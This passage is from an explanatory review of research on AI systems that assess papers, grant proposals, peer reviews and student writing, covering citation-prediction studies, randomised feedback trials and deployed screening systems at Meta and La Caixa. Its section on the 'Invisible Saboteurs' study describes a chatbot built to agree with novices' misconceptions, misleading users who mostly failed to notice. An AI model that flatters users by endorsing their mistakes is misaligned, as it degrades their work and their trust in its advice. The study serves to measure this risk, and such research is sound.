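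Range restriction also has a large effect. The scores that Fang and colleagues studied had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, compared with about 29 for all applications. Their result amounts to a correlation of about 0.09, and applying the formula in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.4 for the full range. This is only an illustration, because it assumes the same linear trend holds for applications that the NIH mostly didn't fund. Some of the trend could have other causes. For example, papers now receive more citations than they did in 1980, and recent grants tend to have better scores because funding has become more competitive.

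Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better clearly stood out, but that scores could not reliably separate the rest, including those near the cut-off. They suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% and then choose among them by lottery.

### What authors know about their own papers

Authors may be able to predict something about their papers' later citations that reviewers miss. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023, a large machine learning conference, to rank their own papers by quality. The researchers did so just after the submission deadline, before seeing any reviews. Su and colleagues then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 papers. The papers that authors ranked first averaged about 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last.

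The table compares each author's highest and lowest papers, first by the author's ranking and then by the reviewers' final scores.

| Papers | Authors' first choice | Authors' last choice | Reviewers' highest | Reviewers' lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.4 citations | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | 12.4 citations | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. For accepted papers, that conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers had scored it below their other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so this paper adds about 3.5 citations to one average in each comparison. Without it, the gap in average citations would be about 10 for the authors' rankings and 11 for the review scores.

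The result for rejected papers is more convincing. Authors' favourites received almost twice as many citations as their last choices, while citations hardly varied with review score. The pattern held when self-citations were excluded. Authors may still have put more effort into promoting or extending their favourites, which would be another case of a judgement helping to cause the outcome.

Rankings are relative, so an author's first choice could still be a poor paper. These authors also had little reason to misreport their views. ICML began using such rankings in its decisions in 2026, so authors now have more reason to consider how a ranking will affect their chances of acceptance.

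### An AI study in which human reviewers did better

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compares several ways of getting scores from a model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, read the titles and abstracts of ICLR 2025 submissions and rated them one at a time, rated them in groups of five, or compared them in pairs. The table shows how the results correlated with later citations for 126 papers, and how much of each correlation remained after controlling for the human reviewers' scores.

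| Source of the score | Correlation with citations | After controlling for human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' average | 0.568 | |
| AI, groups of five | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| AI, pairs | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| AI, one at a time | 0.238 | 0.090 |

The human reviewers did best, but the group ratings contained information that the human scores lacked. The two correlated at only 0.242, so the model was not just giving a less accurate version of the reviewers' opinions. Group rating was also the only AI method that could rank accepted papers by later citations. The others mostly separated likely acceptances from likely rejections.

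The sample probably exaggerates the human lead. Huang and Zhou chose about equal numbers of papers at most score levels, so very good and very bad scores were much more common than in an ordinary year. Judging by their reliability figures, scores in the original sample of 232 papers were nearly twice as spread out as scores across all submissions, the reverse of range restriction. Adjusting for that would lower the human correlation to roughly 0.35 and the AI group-rating correlation to roughly 0.33. The AI correlation falls less because the sampling directly widened the spread of human scores, but widened the spread of AI scores only to the extent that they agreed with the human ones.

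Both adjusted figures are rough, especially since the 126 papers may have had a different spread from the 232. All 126 also had at least one citation and a formal index number, so the sample excludes many papers that nobody noticed. The 95% confidence interval for the group ratings' independent signal runs from 0.129 to 0.460, so Huang and Zhou reasonably present that signal as something to test again.

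### An AI study in which the model did better

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to predict citations. They first trained Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model, on 16,861 papers with their reviews, then rewarded it for giving high ratings to accepted papers that had later received many citations. They tested it on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues had later published.

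The study's main result covers the 1,000 most-cited of these papers. ReviewGuard's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the original human reviewers. The table shows this and other results from the study.

| Papers tested | Human reviewers | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most-cited rejected papers | 0.492 | 0.776 |
| The same, with citations compared within field and year | 0.461 | 0.729 |
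| Rejected papers first public after June 2024 (218) | 0.392 | 0.651 |
| Random fifth of the rejected papers (473) | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| All 2,365 rejected papers | | 0.612 |
| 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, used in training | 0.18 | 0.427 |

The main test set was selected using the outcome itself, since it contains the 1,000 rejected papers that were later cited most. Nobody can identify those papers when they arrive, so the correlation for all 2,365 is more relevant to an editor, and it is much lower, at 0.612. Rasool and colleagues attribute the drop to noise among papers with few citations. But a random fifth of the papers should give a correlation within about 0.06 of that figure, and it gives 0.79. Strangely, the model also did much worse on papers from its training data than on papers it had not trained on.

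The human figure, a correlation of 0.492, has a similar problem. Rasool and colleagues split the 1,000 papers into ten groups by citations, and the average human rating was between 4.69 and 5.32 in every group, with little trend. If individual papers' ratings varied by even half a point, such a slight trend would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. These inconsistencies make the size of ReviewGuard's lead uncertain.

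ReviewGuard plausibly has some lead over human reviewers, because Rasool and colleagues trained it on citations, while conferences ask reviewers whether a paper is sound, new and important. They also trained a simple statistical predictor on each paper's topic, year, original venue, authors and abstract. It reached 0.53, slightly above the human reviewers, without using a language model to write reviews. GPT-4o reached 0.55 with no special training and only the title and abstract. Testing only rejected papers also puts human reviewers at a disadvantage, because the papers were selected using those reviewers' scores.

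The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Huang and Zhou tested an untrained model on a sample that favoured human reviewers, while Rasool and colleagues tested a model trained on citations on a sample that favoured the model. A fair comparison would take all the submissions from one year and also train a predictor on the human reviews, so that the model and the reviews were both used to predict the same outcome.

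### Predicting the past

ReviewGuard may also have had information that wasn't available when the papers were submitted. The test papers date from 2018 to 2025, and Qwen2's original training data could include later discussions of them. Rasool and colleagues tried to limit this by testing papers that first appeared after June 2024, when Qwen2 came out. The correlation fell to 0.651, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain most of the result.

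That test still has a different kind of leakage. The citation training used papers from as late as 2025, with citations counted in December 2025. A model trained this way can learn which topics became popular and apply that knowledge to other papers from the same years, even ones it has never seen. An editor in 2024 would not have had that knowledge. Avoiding this requires training the model only on papers and citation counts from before a fixed date, then testing it on later papers. Rasool and colleagues leave that for future work.

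ReviewGuard would miss most of the papers it is meant to find. Of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations, it rated 20 at 7 or higher, while human reviewers rated three that high. In a smaller test on 91 other rejected papers, only three of the nine it ranked highest had reached 29 citations.

### What citations reward

An author may cite a paper because they built on its method, used its data, or wanted an example of a mistake. Su and colleagues argue that citations are a reasonable measure of influence in AI research, where people test new ideas by using them. But influence also depends on how many people work on the topic. A useful data set for a popular field can receive hundreds of citations while a correct and difficult proof receives ten.

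ReviewGuard's reward shows what this does to a model. The target rating is the number of citations divided by five, up to a maximum of 10, and

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

The model earns a bonus of 4 points if it gives a rating of 7 or higher to a paper with more than 150 citations. The proof with ten citations has a target of 2. A rating of 2 earns the full 10 points, while a rating of 8 earns −0.8, which the training process raises to the minimum of 1. The model therefore learns to give the proof a 2 however good it is. It earns 14 points for giving a 10 to a data set paper with 200 citations.

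Adjusting citations for field and year helps with this problem, and Rasool and colleagues tried a version of the training that did so. The adjustment doesn't remove the effects of fashion within a field or the advantage of a famous author. Training on citations also didn't make the model's reviews more accurate. In a blind comparison of reviews of 40 papers, three experienced reviewers rated ReviewGuard's factual accuracy at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.92 before the citation training, but they found the new reviews more useful to editors.

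If conferences relied on such a score, authors would have a reason to rewrite their titles and abstracts to suit it. The score could also become self-fulfilling, since papers with low scores would get less attention and so fewer citations. Rasool and colleagues warn about both risks and advise against using ReviewGuard to accept or reject papers.

Other outcomes depend on other qualities of the work. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict how often patents would cite each of 107,615 papers on biotechnology. GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the actual counts at 0.49 in pharmacology but only 0.06 in business and management. A historical essay about the microscopist Leeuwenhoek had ten patent citations, although it contains little technology an inventor could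 use.

The predictions worked much better for whole fields than for single papers. When Tao and colleagues averaged across the papers in each field, the rank correlation between predicted and actual impact rose to 0.895. A government could use such averages to decide which fields to watch. The papers dated from 1980 to 2015, so GPT-5-mini's training data could have included information about the later impact of some of them.

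### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

Proposals are harder to judge than papers because the work hasn't been done yet. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected descriptions of methods for language tasks, removed the results, and asked models which of two methods had scored better on a particular benchmark. A model got credit only if it picked the right method in both orders of presentation.

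A model that guessed separately for each order would be right in both orders on 25% of the pairs. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved from about 20% to 77.1% after training on thousands of similar pairs. Another trained version of Qwen3 scored 67.5% on a separate set of 1,750 pairs that other researchers built.

The results were weaker on newer methods from other fields, such as speech synthesis. GPT-5 got 46.0% and the best trained model got 49.1%. Both are well above 25%, but a rule that ignores the order of the options, such as always picking the longer description, would get about 50% if length were unrelated to success. The test therefore doesn't show that the models can identify the more successful method in unfamiliar fields.

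These descriptions also came from finished papers, whose authors already knew what had worked and may have left out ideas that failed or described the successful parts in more detail. One trained model sometimes justified its choice by calling a method "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates. Newer methods often do score better, so a model can get many pairs right by recognising the newer one, but that would not help a researcher choose between two new ideas.

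Two studies by Si and colleagues, which Mule and colleagues cite, are closer to her situation. In the first, from 2024, researchers rated untested ideas from language models and from other researchers, and judged the AI ideas more novel. In the follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and reviewers rated the finished projects. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. An idea can therefore sound original and convincing without working, and a model trained only on ratings of proposals could learn to prefer such ideas.

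The follow-up design also addresses two problems with using outcomes as a standard. Researchers tested ideas that a funder might have rejected, and the ideas were randomly assigned, so better ideas did not systematically go to more capable people. The design is expensive, though, and the final ratings still come from reviewers. Luck also still affects the results, because a good idea can fail when the person testing it has a bug in the code.

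### How to check a probability of success

If a chatbot gives a paper a 40% chance of becoming highly cited, evaluators can check that forecast only across many papers, as with forecasts of review scores. A rank correlation isn't enough, because it depends only on the papers' order, which wouldn't change if every probability were halved.

The Brier score, where lower is better, tests the probabilities, but when success is rare it needs to be compared with a baseline. In the ReviewGuard data, 8.9% of the rejected papers reached 29 citations. Someone who knew nothing about the individual papers could forecast 8.9% for every one and get a Brier score of 0.081, which looks excellent.

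Suppose a model picks out a tenth of the papers, of which 40% succeed, while about 5.4% of the rest succeed. If it forecasts those percentages, its Brier score is 0.070, which is 13% better than forecasting the overall rate for every paper. If it instead forecasts 90% for the group it picked out, its score is 0.095, which is worse than forecasting the overall rate. Both sets of forecasts rank the papers identically, so the model is equally good at finding promising papers, but an author who relied on the 90% forecast to decide where to submit would be badly misled.

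Someone also has to date each forecast and record it before the outcome is known, together with the exact model version, the prompt and a definition of success, such as "at least 29 citations within two years". A fixed period matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations. The model should not have web access that could reveal early reactions, unless the real users would have it too.

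Dating a forecast does not solve the problem of work that nobody accepted. Evaluators can follow rejected papers to other venues, as Rasool and colleagues did, but most of the rejected papers in their data had no match. Rejected grant proposals may leave nothing to follow. The lottery that Fang and colleagues propose for funding decisions would also help here. If a funder drew winners at random from the top 20% of proposals, evaluators could check a model's forecasts across that whole group, without reviewers' preferences affecting which projects went ahead. Comparing winners with losers would also show how much of the later success came from the money.

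## Field trials and systems in use

Comparing AI scores and comments with an external standard shows how good the assessments are, but not whether they help the people who receive them. A school could calibrate a model carefully and still find that its students write no better. Testing whether the assessments help requires comparing people who receive them with similar people who receive something else.

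The best evidence comes from randomised trials in real courses and conferences. These trials assign the AI feedback at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Laboratory experiments also control what each participant sees, but their tasks are short and artificial. Surveys record only what people thought of the feedback. Company reports can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions, but the company chooses which work the AI handles and has an interest in the result.

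### A randomised trial with conference reviewers

The largest trial took place at ICLR 2025, where the AI assessed the reviews rather than the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers drew these categories partly from the reviewer guidelines of several AI conferences, so the system had an external standard.

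Two copies of the model suggested comments on each review, a third merged the suggestions, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. If the feedback passed four automated tests, reviewers received it about an hour after submitting their review and could ignore it. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular data set.

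The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups and selected none, half or all of each paper's reviews for feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews and kept 22,364 as controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system rated another 2,692 good enough already, and its feedback on the other 829 failed the tests.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. These groups aren't quite equivalent, because the first leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but were already good. But even if reviewers revised none of the selected reviews that got no feedback, they revised 22.4% of all the selected reviews, so the system raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

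Being selected for feedback had a small average effect on the text, making reviews 14 words longer. Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added 80 words, but they may already have been more conscientious than the others. The researchers used a language model to estimate that reviewers adopted fewer than a fifth of the suggestions.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted most of the suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which a review's length biased people's judgements of its quality, so the researchers may have preferred some of the revised reviews only because they were longer.

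Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviews, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. With this many papers, the true effect on acceptance could be from about zero to three percentage points.

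The system was meant to make criticisms clearer rather than to change verdicts, so a stable acceptance rate doesn't mean it failed. But the trial did not measure whether the criticisms became more accurate or whether authors improved their papers as a result.

### Better revisions and later essays

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports on a trial with 354 students in a large introductory economics course. Some students received feedback that teaching assistants had written unaided. For the others, an AI system called FeedbackWriter suggested comments that the assistants could accept, edit or dismiss. Students in the FeedbackWriter group produced better revisions. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) compares the effect to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. It also reports that the assistants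 agreed with 88% of the AI's rubric judgements and corrected the other 12%.

This is good evidence that rubric-based AI suggestions can help a human marker, but it doesn't show what the AI would achieve alone. Students gained more when assistants adopted more of the suggestions, but this is weaker evidence because the assistants chose how many to adopt and may have adopted more for essays with more room to improve.

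A student can improve an essay by following the comments without learning anything, so a new essay is a better test of learning. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes a trial with 459 tenth-grade learners of English. One group revised an essay using feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the other received only a general instruction to revise. Both groups then wrote an essay on a new topic. The effect of the AI feedback on the new essays was 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.259), which chance could easily produce.

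An effect of that size would move an average student from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.35, so the feedback could have had a modest benefit or none. GPT-3.5-turbo is also long out of date, and a term of feedback from a current model might have a larger effect.

ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback?* summarises a 2023 analysis of 20 studies of older feedback software, with 2,800 students in total. The analysis found that the software helped on average, but its effects varied widely. The average combines results from revisions and new tasks, so it doesn't show how much students learned.

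More feedback doesn't necessarily lead to more revision. In a randomised experiment with 70 graduate students, those who received feedback on their essays from AI got more of it than those who received feedback from a teacher, but they revised less (*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*).

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) analysed 2,988 appraisals of AI feedback by 283 Estonian students. The students found the feedback helpful more often than not. About a tenth thought it unhelpful, and this view became more common towards the end of the semester. The appraisals measure satisfaction, and without a comparison group they can't show whether the feedback improved anyone's writing.

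### An agreeable chatbot and an interactive rubric

People may not notice when an assistant is making their work worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to fix two programs that trained simple prediction models. Each program had four planted errors, such as data with ten times as many examples of one group as of the other. Each participant worked on one program with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that agreed with them.

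Participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions and got significantly worse results with the agreeable chatbot than with the other one. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately made the chatbots very different. A separate model with the correct solutions identified each participant's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. An ordinary chatbot doesn't have this help, so it would probably correct fewer mistakes than the better of the two. The agreeable chatbot had the same information and endorsed the mistakes anyway, so putting an external standard in the prompt helps only if the model uses it.

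Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tested a tool that shows the writer a rubric with the level the model has chosen for each criterion. The writer can ask why the model chose that level, why not a higher one, and what edits would reach the higher level. In an experiment, 48 people revised a text with this tool, with a rubric they could only read, or with ordinary written AI feedback. The interactive rubric improved the scores most, and its users found it the most helpful.

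A language model gave those scores, and it may overstate the improvement because the tool suggests edits meant to satisfy a model's reading of the rubric. Bai and colleagues checked their scoring against two human experts and found good agreement, which makes a large overstatement less likely.

The tool also converts the levels into a score out of 100, which is easy to misread because a text at the lowest level on every criterion still gets 20. In one example, a text gets levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 on four weighted criteria, for a total of 56, which is less than halfway between 20 and 100.

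Users can also write their own rubrics and get AI feedback on how clear and complete the criteria are. This can make the assessment more relevant, but a rubric the writer can change is not independent of the writer's wishes. If a student relaxes the evidence criterion after getting a 2, a higher score doesn't mean the essay has improved.

### Why approval is weak evidence of accuracy

The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence produced the largest collection of opinions about AI reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, from the problem it addressed to its correctness and significance, and could run code and search the web. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human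 reviewers.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews led by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and by 0.61 for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. However, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

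These answers show that many respondents valued the reviews, but they are weaker evidence that the reviews were right. An author can easily see that a review lists many technical errors, but has to check each one to know whether it is real. Scientists took hundreds of hours to check the criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers. Bo and colleagues' participants had a practical task with measurable results, and most still couldn't tell which chatbot had misled them.

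Self-selection is another problem. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about the AI reviews, or about one for every 40 papers, and those who responded may have had unusually strong opinions. If half of all authors found their AI review useful, and those authors were twice as likely to respond as the rest, two-thirds of the responses would be favourable, and a larger survey would have the same bias.

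Authors gave 29% of the questionnaire responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews, so the overall comparison also partly compares committee members' opinions with authors'. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the reviews improved decisions. Among committee members, 55.6% said the AI review hadn't changed their view of the paper. Another 13.8% said it had, but the change could have made their judgment worse.

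A separate test in the same study gives more direct evidence of accuracy. The researchers had a model plant 783 errors in published papers and checked whether the AI reviews found them. The full system found 64%, and a single prompt found 43%. The full system found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about significance, which fits the respondents' complaint. Another model judged whether each review had found the error. The test also didn't count false criticisms, so a long review full of mistakes could have scored well.

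### Code changes that skip human review

Some organisations already let AI assessments affect real decisions, but restrict what the AI can decide. Meta uses a system called RADAR to approve low-risk changes to its software, and the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI to flag weak grant proposals.

| | RADAR | La Caixa |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Approve a change that passes every check | Recommend removing a proposal before peer review |
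| What happens to other work | A person reviews it | It goes to ordinary peer review |
| Who can overrule the AI | Reviewers can reject an automated change before it takes effect, and human authors can wait for a human reviewer | Either of two human reviewers can restore the proposal |
| What the organisation monitors | Reversed changes and production incidents | Data quality and possible bias, with a comparison against funding results in a 2022 trial |

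*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR's checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident. By default, a change by a human author must be among the safest 5%, while changes from some trusted automated sources need only be among the safest 50%. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that every part is safe. Operators can pause automation for any source that causes an incident.

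RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed were reversed one-third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. RADAR was designed to handle safer changes, so these figures don't show that the AI reviews code as well as a person. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of those that cause incidents. A change from the other 90% is about 7% as likely to cause an incident as one from the riskiest 10%, before any language model has read it.

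The rates also cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not put into use itself. If some of those never took effect, they couldn't have caused incidents, and including them would make the rates look lower. Randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers would give a fairer comparison, though it wouldn't measure all the benefits of human review, such as spreading knowledge of the code among engineers.

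Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

### Grant proposals that skip peer review

La Caixa receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and has historically funded about 5% of them. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) describes how the foundation reduces the number that reach peer review. Three language models, trained to classify text rather than to chat, learned from earlier proposals and their review scores. They flag a proposal only if all three put it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then read each flagged proposal, and it goes to peer review if either of them has a reasonable doubt.

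In 2022, the foundation ran this process alongside the normal one without letting it affect any decisions. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the human reviewers restored 30. The foundation funded one of the 86 proposals that the process would have removed. About four of 86 randomly chosen proposals would have won funding, so the screening seems to have been better than chance, though the numbers are small.

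The human check failed in that case because both reviewers agreed with the models. This may be partly because reviewers know why they are seeing a proposal and feel some pressure to agree. The reviewers also rejected one of 13 unflagged proposals that the researchers had mixed in, and it too won funding. Both projects were unlike those the programme usually funds. The reviewers asked the foundation to emphasise this risk more in its guidelines.

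The process affected real decisions in 2023. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and reviewers restored 35, one of which reached the interview stage but did not win funding. The other 63 never went to peer review, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded. The mistake in the 2022 trial was discovered only because the normal process continued in parallel. The foundation has kept using the system, which flagged 122 of 714 applications in 2025, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

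Thelwall and colleagues suggest a similar role for language models after testing them on British proposals. They consider the models' scores too weak to replace the final panel but possibly good enough to help identify the weakest applications. At that stage, it makes sense for one person's doubt about removing a proposal to outweigh three models, because a wrongly removed proposal loses its chance of funding, while wrongly restoring one only adds some reviewing time.

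Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions of La Caixa's models to learn from removed proposals as further examples of weak ones. If the process wrongly removes an unusual proposal, the next version may be more likely to flag similar ones. Sending a random sample of flagged proposals through full peer review each year would help the foundation find such mistakes before the models learn from them.
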